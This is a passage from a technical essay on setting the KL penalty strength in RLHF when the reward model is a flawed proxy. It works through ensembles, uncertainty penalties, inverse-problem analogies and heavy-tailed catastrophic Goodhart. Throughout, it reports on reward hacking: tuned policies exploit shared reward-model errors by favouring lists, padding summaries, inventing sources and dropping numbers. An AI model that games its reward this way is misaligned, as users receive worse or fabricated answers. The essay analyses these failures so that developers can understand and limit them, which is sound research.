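The developer could penalize distance by scoring each setting with E_λ[r] − c · KL. The derivative of the KL divergence is λ · Var_λ(r), so the derivative of this score is (1 − cλ) · Var_λ(r), which is zero at λ = 1/c. The score therefore peaks at β = c, so the search just returns the penalty weight that the developer chose.

A developer can optimize against r and score the results with a second reward model, r′. The derivative then becomes Cov_λ(r′, r), which can fall to zero and produce a real peak, but any error that the two models share adds to this covariance just as true reward does. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) judged their tuned policies both with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and with PaLM-2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM-2 evaluation revealed more reward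 hacking, with win rates that fell as the policies moved away from the base policy. A developer who chose β using the larger reward model would probably have allowed too much optimization.

### Scoring predictions of human preferences

The comparisons behind a reward model are real outcomes, because a person looked at two replies and chose one. A reward model with parameters θ predicts these choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

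1 / ( 1 + exp( r_θ(b) − r_θ(a) ) ).

SafeBayes can therefore run as intended, with each comparison as one outcome. It is a reasonable way to choose η, the weight given to the comparisons relative to the prior on θ. This η affects what the developer believes about the reward. The policy's β is a separate parameter that sets how far the policy moves once the developer has a reward to optimize.

The comparisons give the reward a natural unit, since raising a reply's reward by one point multiplies the odds that a rater prefers it by e ≈ 2.7. This makes the scale of β less arbitrary, but it doesn't determine how many points of reward should justify one more nat of KL divergence.

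The comparisons may contain little information about a tuned policy, for example when a feature never varied in training. Suppose the reward is w₁ times a reply's relevance, plus w₂ if the reply cites a source, and the labeled replies came from an older chatbot that never cited anything. In every comparison, w₂ is multiplied by zero, so every value of w₂ fits the data equally well. SafeBayes and cross-validation give w₂ = 3 and w₂ = −3 the same score, and the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior at any η.

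Now suppose that training happened to produce w₂ = 3, and that the current base policy cites a source in one reply out of 1,000. If replies with and without sources are equally relevant, optimization changes the share that cite one as follows:

| λ | Replies that cite a source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 89% |

This is a serious problem if the chatbot invents its sources. Held-out comparisons from the older chatbot won't reveal it, no matter how many there are.

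Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, measure this exposure with a *coverage coefficient*, D. D² is the largest possible ratio between the squared error on one reply and the mean squared error over the base policy's replies. A feature that appears in one reply out of 1,000 can make this ratio 1,000. A mean squared error of only 0.01 then allows an error of √10 ≈ 3.2 points on every reply with the feature. The ratio has no limit if the feature never appears.

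In their analysis, stronger optimization calls for more ratings, because one term in their bound on the number of ratings needed grows with λ²D². But they take λ as given. They also assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, so their bound covers the error from having too few ratings but not the error from a reward model that couldn't match the true reward with any number of ratings.

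Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models can predict preferences about equally well but steer a policy toward different replies. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining runs. On ordinary held-out data, models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful dialogue. A developer could hardly have used held-out accuracy to choose between them.

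### Matching information without a benchmark

Holmes and Walker's information matching needs a benchmark experiment in which the right learning rate is known.

Their measure of learning, the Fisher divergence, carries over to policies easily. The slope of log π_λ − log π0 is λ times the slope of r, so the divergence grows with λ². Texts have no slopes, but the variance of log(π_λ/π0) under the base policy can play the same role, and it equals

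λ² · Var₀(r),

where Var₀ is the variance under the base policy. For the three replies, Var₀(r) is 0.45, which gives a gain of 0.11 at β = 2 and 1.8 at β = 0.5.

To choose λ, the developer now needs a target gain G, which gives λ = √(G/0.45). A target of 1 gives λ ≈ 1.5, and a target of 4 gives λ ≈ 3. Nothing in the problem determines G, so choosing G is equivalent to choosing λ directly. Even a perfect reward model would not make λ = 1 a benchmark, because a developer who cared only about the reward would then optimize without limit.

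The developer might replace the missing rater choices with choices simulated from the reward model. Both expectations in Holmes and Walker's formula then come from the same distribution, so their ratio is 1 and the formula returns a strength of λ = 1 for every reward model, even though the right λ depends on the scale of the scores.

### Resampling the labels

The coverage search and Lyddon's bootstrap rule both depend on how much an estimate varies between data sets. A developer can simulate this variation by resampling the human comparisons, fitting a new reward model to each sample, and recording how much a reply's score changes. Rerunning the same reward model doesn't help, because its score doesn't change. In the one-parameter normal case, Lyddon's rule sets η to one divided by the variance, so zero variance would mean no regularization.

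Refitting does produce variation, but only of one kind. Write the score of a reply in refit b as

r_b = t + s + e_b,

where t is the true reward, s is an error that every refit shares, and e_b is the part that changes with the sample. When the developer subtracts one refit from another, both t and s cancel. The spread therefore measures e_b alone.

Suppose the confident reply C has a true reward of −1, but the raters are easily impressed and their choices imply a reward of 2. The refits might then give C an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, for a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. Four times as many labels would narrow the interval to about 1.8 to 2.2. The coverage search would accept these intervals because it checks whether they contain the score from the original fit, which has the same error s. The medical threshold in Wu and Martin's logistic example went wrong in the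 same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in *ensembles*, groups of reward models whose scores they combined. Their most varied ensembles had five members, each from a separate pretraining run. Averaging the members' scores helped. In best-of-n selection of summaries, such ensembles of the largest reward models won 90% of comparisons with the base policy, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model of the same size.

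But some errors remained. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of replies used a list format. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% did, both when the policy was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained against any one of three members alone. Policies trained for summary quality produced summaries twice as long as before, and those trained for factual accuracy omitted many of the numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Refits on bootstrapped labels would usually start from a single pretrained model, so they would also share any errors from pretraining.

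Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from those data. Optimization pushes a policy into those distant regions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's actual error, partly because the ensemble members came from one language model.

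| Criterion | Observation it needs | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Outcomes not used in fitting | Proxy scores | Always selects the largest λ |
| Outcome scoring | Outcomes not used in fitting | Held-out human comparisons | Sets η for the reward parameters; leaves β open |
| Information matching | A benchmark where the right strength is known | The reward model's own predictions | Strength of 1 at any reward scale |
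| Coverage calibration | Variation between data sets, around an acceptable target | Refits on resampled labels | Measures sampling error; misses shared bias |

### When independent noise is the only error

There is a favorable case in which a statistical correction gives exactly the right β. Suppose that the proxy is r = t + ε, and that under the base policy the true reward t and the noise ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Suppose also that leaving the base policy has a real cost of c per nat, perhaps because the chatbot's answers become less varied. The developer wants to maximize

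E[t] − c · KL

but sees only r.

As Gao and colleagues showed, each extra point of proxy reward in this setting brings, on average, ρ = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(ε)) points of true reward. For any policy that chooses between replies only by their proxy scores, E[t] therefore equals ρ · E[r]. Putting this into the objective and dividing by ρ gives

E[r] − (c/ρ) · KL.

This is the ordinary KL-regularized objective with

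β = c/ρ = c · ( 1 + Var(ε)/Var(t) ).

If the noise variance is 1, the signal variance is 4 and c = 0.1, the best coefficient is β = 0.125. A developer who ignored the noise would use β = 0.1. The correction works much like a learning rate, reducing λ from 10 to 8 because the proxy should get only 80% of the weight it would have without noise.

At strength λ, the mean true reward is 4λ and the KL divergence is 5λ²/2. The correction therefore brings only a modest gain here, raising the true objective from 15 at β = 0.1 to 16 at β = 0.125. Overcorrecting can be much worse than not correcting, since the objective is only 7 at β = 0.5.

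The formula also shows that noise alone is no reason to regularize. If c = 0, the best β is zero at any noise level, because the noise only multiplies c. The developer must already know c, which might come from how much they value varied replies, the first of the two reasons for a KL penalty given at the start.

The normality assumption has to hold very far into the tail. At β = 0.125, the policy is 160 nats from the base policy, compared with only about 10 nats for best-of-60,000, and its average proxy score is almost 18 standard deviations above the base policy's average. Nobody could check the distribution of errors that far out. With c = 1, the formula gives β = 1.25 and a distance of 1.6 nats, where the assumption is much easier to believe.

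Within this model, the developer can estimate the noise variance without any true rewards. If two people rate each reply with independent errors, the developer can estimate Var(ε) as half the mean squared difference between their ratings, and Var(t) as the covariance between the ratings. Using the average of k such ratings as the proxy divides the noise variance by k. With four ratings per reply, the best coefficient in the example would fall from 0.125 to about 0.106.

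Repeated ratings can't separate true reward from an error that both raters make. Let s be a shared error, independent of t, in addition to each rater's own noise. The covariance between the ratings is now Var(t) + Var(s), and all of it looks like signal. Here are three situations that produce the same rating data, with a noise variance of 1 and c = 0.1:

| Var(t) | Var(s) | Best β | β from repeated ratings |
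|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

When the errors are normal but may be correlated with the true reward, the best coefficient is c · Var(r) / Cov(t, r). The developer can measure Var(r) but not Cov(t, r), which depends on the true reward. This covariance can be negative if raters prefer a quality that makes replies worse. In that case, the best policy is the base policy.

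*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports good results under conditions close to the favorable case. The method gives less weight to a reward when human annotators or members of an ensemble disagree about it. With 10% to 30% Gaussian noise in the annotations, it kept safety violations near zero, while the comparison methods got steadily worse. This is encouraging for noisy labels, but Gaussian noise makes annotators disagree, so the test doesn't cover mistakes they share.

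### Wrong spread and wrong target

For a normal mean with a flat prior, the learning rate η changes the posterior's width but not its centre. For a policy whose base distribution of proxy scores is normal with mean zero, the tuned distribution has mean λ · Var₀(r) and variance Var₀(r), so changing the strength λ only shifts the centre. A method that chooses η by checking a width therefore can't distinguish between values of λ in this example.

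Correcting the width is worthwhile when the posterior gathers around an acceptable target. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the pseudo-true parameter is often of no interest in itself, but that it can be the best choice for certain *associated* tasks. In a linear model with noise variance σ², the expected log-loss of a member is

(expected squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

For any fixed σ², the member with the lowest log-loss also has the lowest squared error. A statistician who wants accurate predictions can therefore estimate the pseudo-true parameter, even though the model misspecifies the noise.

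Wu and Martin explain why a small η can then help. Let p* be the true density and θ† the pseudo-true parameter. They describe an imaginary model that gives each parameter θ the density

p*(x, y) · [ f(y | x; θ) / f(y | x; θ†) ]^η.

At θ = θ†, the ratio is 1 and the density is exactly the true one, so this model is correct. Its ordinary posterior is the generalized posterior with learning rate η. The construction works only if η is small enough that each density has total probability at most one. Nobody can write the model down without knowing p* and θ†, but it shows how tempering can turn the posterior of a wrong model into the posterior of a correct one with the same pseudo-true parameter.

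Changing λ also preserves the proxy's target, but the result is worse. Multiplying every score by a positive λ leaves the ranking of the replies unchanged, so if the reward model ranks an invented answer first, a smaller λ only makes the chatbot give that answer less often. In the earlier example where only reply B was right, the best β was about 1.12. That value stopped the chatbot on its way towards C, at the point where B, the short answer, was most common.

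*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it, and the paper argues for correcting the reward itself. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly note that the penalty doesn't directly address reward model errors, and that a developer would want to move away from the base policy wherever an improvement is certain. The penalty is still valuable when nobody knows how to repair the proxy, but the right penalty strength, β, depends on how bad the proxy is.

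### Can a posterior over rewards close the gap?

There is a good argument that Bayesian methods could solve this problem. The developer would keep a probability distribution over possible true rewards and optimize each reply's average reward under it, instead of tempering the policy. If that distribution were right, the developer could penalize only the real cost, c, and would not need a separate method for choosing β. In the normal example, the average true reward of a reply with proxy score r is 0.8r, and optimizing 0.8r at β = 0.1 gives exactly the same policy as optimizing r at β = 0.125.

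The difficulty then becomes choosing the distribution, which has to cover the ways the proxy might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose deriving it from the circumstances in which someone wrote the proxy. They treat a reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. Designers are likely to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environments they have in mind, so rewards that would produce the same behavior in those environments should be about equally likely.

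"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that crosses a grid of grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer forgot about lava, which covers 5% of the test maps and appears nowhere in training. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. Under inverse reward design, the robot remains uncertain about the reward weight on lava because the training maps contain no evidence about it, so the robot can plan a route around the lava. This worked reliably in the simplest tests, where the robot could identify each terrain directly. All the methods did much worse when the robot had to rely on the output of a classifier that didn't know about lava.

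The same reasoning would help with the chatbot that had never cited a source. An ordinary reward model might give sources three points by accident, whereas the posterior would show that their value was unknown. The statistical criteria for η don't provide this advantage.

But uncertainty doesn't make a robot cautious by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing the average reward is the same as planning with the posterior mean, which ignores the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) says the same of its own planner. To keep the robot out of the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it maximize its reward under the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. They had to choose whether to take the worst case at each step or over the whole route, and what to count as zero reward, since both choices changed the robot's behavior.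 They made these choices by comparing results in the test environment, where they knew the true reward.

The amount of trust in the designer is another free parameter. In one of the method's approximations, the robot treats the proxy as a set of expert demonstrations, and a competence parameter sets how many demonstrations it counts for. Like η, this parameter is a power on the likelihood. A developer who adopts the method to avoid choosing a regularization strength therefore still has to choose a value for the designer's competence. Setting that value from data would require observations of how well past designers captured what they wanted.

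The prior must also give some weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any space of true rewards, as long as someone can supply a prior and approximate the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer's errors are independent and leave systematic bias to future work. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* combines several proxies written for different environments and treats them as independent given the true reward. If the designer makes the same mistake in five proxies, it enters the posterior as five separate pieces of evidence.

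### How uncertainty should change the reward

Even with a good measure of uncertainty, there is a choice about which way to use it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two answers for a reply whose reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². One averages over the uncertainty inside the exponential that defines the tuned policy. The other lets an imaginary adversary lower the reward at a price of β per nat. The resulting scores are

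μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β).

With μ = 2, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the first score is 3 and the second is 1. The first, which the paper derives by Bayesian marginalization, raises the score of uncertain replies and so would encourage the behavior a developer fears. The second is more cautious because it lowers the score of uncertain replies.

Both formulas take β as an input. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's β and the adversary's β serve different purposes and need not be equal, but they use one value for simplicity. Choosing the KL coefficient therefore also sets the size of the uncertainty penalty.

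Their cautious version does contain a useful brake, though. With λ = 1/β, it changes the log odds of an uncertain reply, relative to one with a certain score of zero, by

λμ − λ²σ²/2.

For μ = 2 and σ = 1, the change in log-odds rises to 2 at λ = 2 and returns to zero at λ = 4, so strong optimization eventually makes the reply less common again. If ensemble members all make the same mistake, σ might be only 0.1. The change at λ = 4 would then be 7.92, multiplying the odds by about 2,750. The penalty therefore has little effect on errors the members share, though it does limit errors that cause disagreement.

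Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the formula helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. They also warn that standard training discards information about that uncertainty, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label. Small ensembles also estimate the variance imprecisely, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

### Evidence from uncertainty penalties

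Several experiments support penalizing uncertainty. In a summarization task, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that optimizing an ensemble's average score still led to substantial overoptimization. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimization, according to a gold reward model. The proxy score also fell, perhaps because the penalty discouraged unfamiliar replies, good or bad. Inverse reward design has the same drawback, because a robot that avoids unknown terrain will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

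Eisenstein and colleagues got less favorable results. They penalized disagreement in two ways, by subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's average score and by taking the lowest score of any member. Both did slightly better than the plain average for the smaller summarization models, but the average usually did about as well as anything else. If disagreement had been a good guide to the remaining errors, penalizing it should have helped more.

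Keeping a policy closer to its reference during offline training may make it less safe if training continues online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplified reward hacking in reasoning models during the online stage. In that study, three reward models trained on bootstrap samples supplied both the proxy reward and the measure of uncertainty.

The source of the labels probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for summaries and dialogue. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used the same gold reward model to label every training pair and to score the final replies. Their small proxy could still approximate the gold model poorly, but the labels had no systematic error relative to the standard used for evaluation.

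Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a *Laplace approximation*, which fits a normal distribution around the reward model's trained parameters. They tested best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with 12,500 replies each. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Subtracting k times the variance or standard deviation from the reward considerably reduced this fall. But k is another free parameter, and they used the gold model's scores to compare its values.

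## Can any rule find the right strength from the proxy alone?

Every method in the last section needed a number that the proxy could not supply. A short argument shows that no method can reliably find the right strength if its only inputs are the base policy and the proxy reward.

### Two worlds with the same proxy

The argument has three premises:

1. The rule's inputs are the base policy, the proxy reward and anything that follows from them, such as sampled replies, their scores, and the KL divergence at each optimization strength λ.
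2. Two worlds can have the same base policy and the same proxy but different true rewards.
3. The best λ can differ between these worlds.

The rule receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it chooses the same λ, and that λ is wrong in at least one of them.

The first premise only defines a proxy-only rule. The second needs more care, because a developer who still has the human comparisons used to train a reward model has more than the proxy, and may be able to tell the two worlds apart with those comparisons. This is impossible if both worlds would have produced the same comparisons with the same probabilities, as with the chatbot whose training replies never cited a source and with any mistake that all the raters share.

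An example supports the third premise. Suppose that the base policy's proxy scores, u, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that replies with score u have an average true reward of

u − k·u².

For positive k, the true reward rises with the score until u = 1/(2k) and then falls, perhaps because the highest-scoring replies are padded or made up. As in the earlier normal example, tuning at strength λ moves the mean to λ and leaves the variance at 1, so the KL divergence is λ²/2. The mean of u² rises from 1 to λ² + 1, and the gain in true reward over the base policy is therefore

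λ − k·λ².

The gain is largest at λ = 1/(2k), where it equals 1/(4k). Gao and colleagues measured the same quadratic shape for best-of-n, with √KL in place of λ.

| λ | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | True gain if k = 0.1 | True gain if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |

A developer without true rewards can compute only the first three columns, which are the same in both worlds. If k = 0.1, the best choice is λ = 5, which gains 2.5. If k = 0.5, the best choice is λ = 1, which gains 0.5, and λ = 5 loses 7.5.

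As before, more samples don't help, and neither does choosing λ at random. Both gain curves are concave, so always using the average of the random values would give at least as much expected gain in each world.

The argument does not show that the mistake must forfeit much of the possible gain. If the developer knew that k was between 0.4 and 0.6, λ = 1 would secure at least 96% of the best possible gain. The size of the loss depends on how different the possible worlds are, which the developer can't learn from the proxy.

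### Putting a prior on k

A Bayesian developer can choose λ without knowing k by assigning a probability to each possible value of k and picking the λ with the highest expected gain. But observing the proxy doesn't change those probabilities. The posterior odds between two worlds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the data's probability in one world to its probability in the other, and here that ratio is 1.

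If a developer considers k = 0.1 and k = 0.5 equally likely, the mean of k is 0.3 and the best λ is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The best λ rises to 3.57 if the developer considers k = 0.5 10% likely, and falls to 1.09 if they consider it 90% likely.

Spreading the probability evenly gives different answers depending on what the developer spreads it over. If every k between 0.1 and 0.5 is equally likely, the answer is again 1.67. If instead every value of the best λ between 1 and 5 is equally likely, the mean of k is about 0.20 and the answer is 2.49. Both look like reasonable ways to express ignorance.

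Some decision rules don't need probabilities. *Maximin* chooses the λ with the highest gain in the worst world. For any positive λ, the gain is lower when k = 0.5, so maximin gives λ = 1. *Minimax regret* chooses the λ that minimizes the larger of the two worlds' shortfalls from their best possible gain. The shortfall is 0.5·(λ − 1)² when k = 0.5 and 0.1·(5 − λ)² in the other world. The larger shortfall is smallest where the two are equal, at λ = √5 ≈ 2.24, where both are 0.76.

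| Decision rule | λ | True gain if k = 0.1 | True gain if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.67 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Minimax regret | 2.24 | 1.74 | −0.26 |

Minimax regret makes the chatbot slightly worse than the base policy if k = 0.5, but gives a larger gain if k = 0.1. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on the product.

These rules still depend on which worlds the developer includes. If k = 2 is also possible, the maximin answer falls from 1 to 0.25 and the minimax-regret answer from 2.24 to 1.12. If the true reward might be −u, every positive λ lowers the true reward in that world, so maximin leaves the base policy unchanged.

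A prior can still be the right choice for a developer who knows something about how similar reward models have failed. But someone must have gained that knowledge by comparing those models with true rewards.

### A similar theorem about inverse problems

Mathematicians have studied a closely related question for decades. In an *inverse problem*, they want to recover an unknown signal x from measurements

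y = T·x + noise,

where T is a known process that turns signals into measurements. Sharpening a blurred photograph is an everyday example. The problem is *ill-posed* when tiny changes in the measurements can correspond to huge changes in the signal, so that simply reversing T would turn a little noise into a large error.

The standard remedy is again regularization. The Tikhonov method, for example, picks the x that minimizes

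‖T·x − y‖² + α·‖x‖².

The parameter α acts much like the KL coefficient β. If α is too large, the solution loses real detail, and if it is too small, the solution is full of amplified noise.

Many rules for choosing α use the noise level δ, an upper bound on the size of the noise. With Morozov's *discrepancy principle*, the user chooses the largest α for which the solution fits the measurements to within slightly more than δ. A closer fit would start to reproduce noise, because the true signal itself may miss the measurements by δ. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) classifies rules by their inputs: *a priori* rules use only δ, *a posteriori* rules use δ and the measurements, and *heuristic* rules use only the measurements.

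*Remarks on the choice of regularization parameter from quasioptimality and relation tests* (Bakushinskii, 1984) showed that no heuristic rule gives a convergent method for an ill-posed problem, a result now called the Bakushinskii veto. A method is convergent if, for every possible set of exact data, the largest error that noise of size δ or less could cause goes to zero as δ does.

*Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) gives a short proof that no heuristic rule can yield a convergent method for an ill-posed problem. Suppose that one did, and let R(y) be its solution from measurements y. If y is exact, convergence requires R(y) to be the exact solution, because the noise level δ can be as small as we like while y stays the same. Now take a sequence of exact data sets y₁, y₂, … that approaches y. Each yₙ could also be a noisy measurement of y, with a noise level equal to the distance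 between them. As that distance shrinks, convergence requires R(yₙ) to approach the solution for y. But R(yₙ) is also the exact solution for yₙ, so nearby data always have nearby solutions, and the problem is not ill-posed.

Suppose T divides the jth component of a signal by j, and the measurements are zero except for 0.001 in component 1,000. The signal might have a ripple of size 1 in that component, or it might be zero and the measurement might contain noise of size 0.001. A rule that uses δ can distinguish these cases by keeping the ripple if δ is 0.00001 and discarding it if δ is 0.001. A heuristic rule, which doesn't use δ, has to return the same answer in both cases.

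This is the same kind of argument as the one about two worlds. The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee as noise vanishes, but it does not show that every rule needs the noise level. A heuristic rule may still do well on most real measurements. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* also notes that the theorem does not cover finite-dimensional problems, though heuristic rules for these must depend on the dimension.

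### Why heuristic rules often work anyway

In the *L-curve* method, the user plots the misfit, ‖T·x − y‖, against the solution size, ‖x‖, for many values of α. On logarithmic scales the plot often looks like an L. Along one arm, reducing α improves the fit with little growth in the solution. Along the other, the solution grows quickly while the fit barely improves, which suggests that the solution is reproducing noise. The user picks the α at the corner. Under the *quasi-optimality* rule, another heuristic, the user picks the α on a grid where moving to the next value changes the solution least.

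Such rules can do very well. *Q-curve and area rules for choosing heuristic parameter in Tikhonov regularization* (2018) reports results comparable to those of the discrepancy principle with the exact noise level on a large set of test problems. The exact noise level is often unknown in practice, which *Heuristic parameter choice in Tikhonov method from minimizers of the quasi-optimality function* (2017) gives as one reason heuristic rules are popular.

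They work because real noise seldom looks like the noise in the proof. The proof needs noise that could have come from a signal, like the single ripple above. T usually smooths signals, whereas random errors are rough, so the misfit between a smooth solution and the measurements gives a fair estimate of the noise level. Cross-validation uses the same difference. A left-out measurement shares the smooth signal with its neighbors, but its noise is independent of theirs, so a solution that has fitted the neighbors' noise will predict it badly.

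Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, give a condition that makes "rough" precise. Let eᵢ be the noise in component i and sᵢ the square of the factor by which T multiplies that component. There must be a constant C such that, for every α in the range,

Σ over sᵢ ≥ α of (α/sᵢ)·eᵢ² ≤ C · Σ over sᵢ ≤ α of eᵢ².

The right-hand side is the noise in the components that T shrinks the most, so the condition requires enough noise there. The single ripple violates it because once α is below that component's sᵢ, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is not. *Convergence analysis of minimization-based noise level-free parameter choice rules* (Kindermann, 2011) had already used a noise condition to prove convergence for quasi-optimality and related rules. The original L-curve has no such proof, but Kindermann and Raik proposed a simplified version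 for which they supplied one.

Statistical assumptions can replace a condition on each individual error. Becker (2010), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, shows that the veto still holds if the noise can have any distribution with mean zero and bounded covariance. But if the distribution is known apart from its scale, a convergent heuristic rule may exist. In her example, the noise is Gaussian and independent from point to point. She estimates the noise level δ from the squared differences between neighboring measurements, since a smooth curve hardly changes between them, and uses the estimate in a rule that needs δ.

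Jahn (2022), in *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems*, gives a rule for white noise that doesn't need to be Gaussian. The rule decides how many components to keep and uses some of the others only for validation. Jahn proves that the probability of an error larger than any fixed size goes to zero as the noise vanishes. The average squared error can still go to infinity, because the rare large errors grow faster than their probability shrinks. In his counterexample, the true signal is zero and the average squared error at noise level δ is at least 1/(4δ), or 250 at δ = 0.001.

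Repeated measurements are another way around the veto. In *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (2018), the user averages many measurements of the same signal and estimates the noise level from how much they differ, without knowing the noise distribution.

Data-driven choices can also fail badly. One such rule picks the α that minimizes *Stein's unbiased risk estimate* (SURE), a formula that estimates a solution's error from the measurements. In the numerical experiments in *Risk estimators for choosing regularization parameters in ill-posed problems*, this rule often selected an α far too small to stabilize the solution as problems became more ill-posed.

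### How far the comparison holds

Inverse problems offer some reason for hope, because useful rules exist there despite an impossibility theorem. But those rules depend on a known difference between signal and noise. To use similar rules, a developer would need to know some way in which the proxy's errors look different from true reward.

Independent rating errors change when someone else rates the same reply, so repeated ratings can be used to estimate noise, just as repeated measurements can. An error that all the raters share stays the same across ratings, so it looks exactly like a real difference in quality.

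Without such a difference, an L-curve for a policy gives little basis for choosing a strength. The natural version plots mean proxy reward against KL divergence. In the example with normal scores, the mean proxy reward is λ and the KL divergence is λ²/2, so the plot on logarithmic scales is a straight line for every k, with no corner to choose. The curve for the three replies to the customer's question does flatten, but the flattening does not depend on the true reward.

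The veto also doesn't imply the result about proxies, because it concerns infinite-dimensional problems in the limit where the noise disappears. A reward model's shared errors need not shrink, and the example with normal scores has only one unknown number. The argument about two worlds is therefore simpler, and its conclusion is harder to avoid.

The theorem shows precisely how outside information helps. In an inverse problem, knowing the noise level δ is enough to restore convergence. For a policy, the counterpart would be an assumed bound on the proxy's error. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* proves that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even with δ, so estimating the remaining error also requires an assumption about the signal, usually about how smooth it is.

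Finally, mathematicians know from tests on problems with known solutions that heuristic rules often work. Justifying the same trust in a proxy-only rule for β would require testing it against measurements of the true reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which no β guarantees any gain, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing the right one.

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−ax) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

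Such a policy behaves like the base policy most of the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. To build one, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs score at least t, so they add at least c to the mean. If P(t) was their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) ).

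For a heavy tail, −log P(t) grows more slowly than t, so this cost goes to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, it does not. The table compares P(t) = t⁻³ with P(t) = exp(−t), using c = 10:

| Tail | Threshold t | New probability above t | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |
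| Exponential | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Exponential | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 |

Now suppose the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward is light-tailed. A policy very close to the base policy then can't have a much higher true reward. For example, if the true reward is normal with variance 1, a distance of d nats can raise its mean by at most √(2d), which is about 0.02 for the second row of the table. In that row, the proxy reward has risen by 15 while the true reward has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. This part of their analysis does not assume that the error and the true reward are independent.

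If the proxy r is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum, however large β is. The constant Z in the closed form for the best policy is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy, and this average is infinite at every β.

Kwa and colleagues also claim a positive result: if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. This theorem is slightly too strong. Take a standard normal true reward and an exponential error with mean 1, both light-tailed under their definition. The mean true reward is then λ for any λ below 1, but at λ = 1 the constant Z becomes infinite and there is no best policy. The result holds if both tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

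They reach similar conclusions for a system that keeps only outputs above a proxy threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. With independent errors, no threshold can lower the mean below that level, so the best threshold is between no filtering and an extremely high cutoff.

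A developer can check the proxy for a heavy tail without any true rewards, but can't tell from the proxy alone whether the tail comes from the true reward or the error. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, one heavy-tailed and the other light-tailed. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, stricter thresholds on the proxy eventually bring ever larger gains in true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very strict threshold brings almost no gain. The proxy and the base policy can be identical in the two cases.

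### Tails of real reward models

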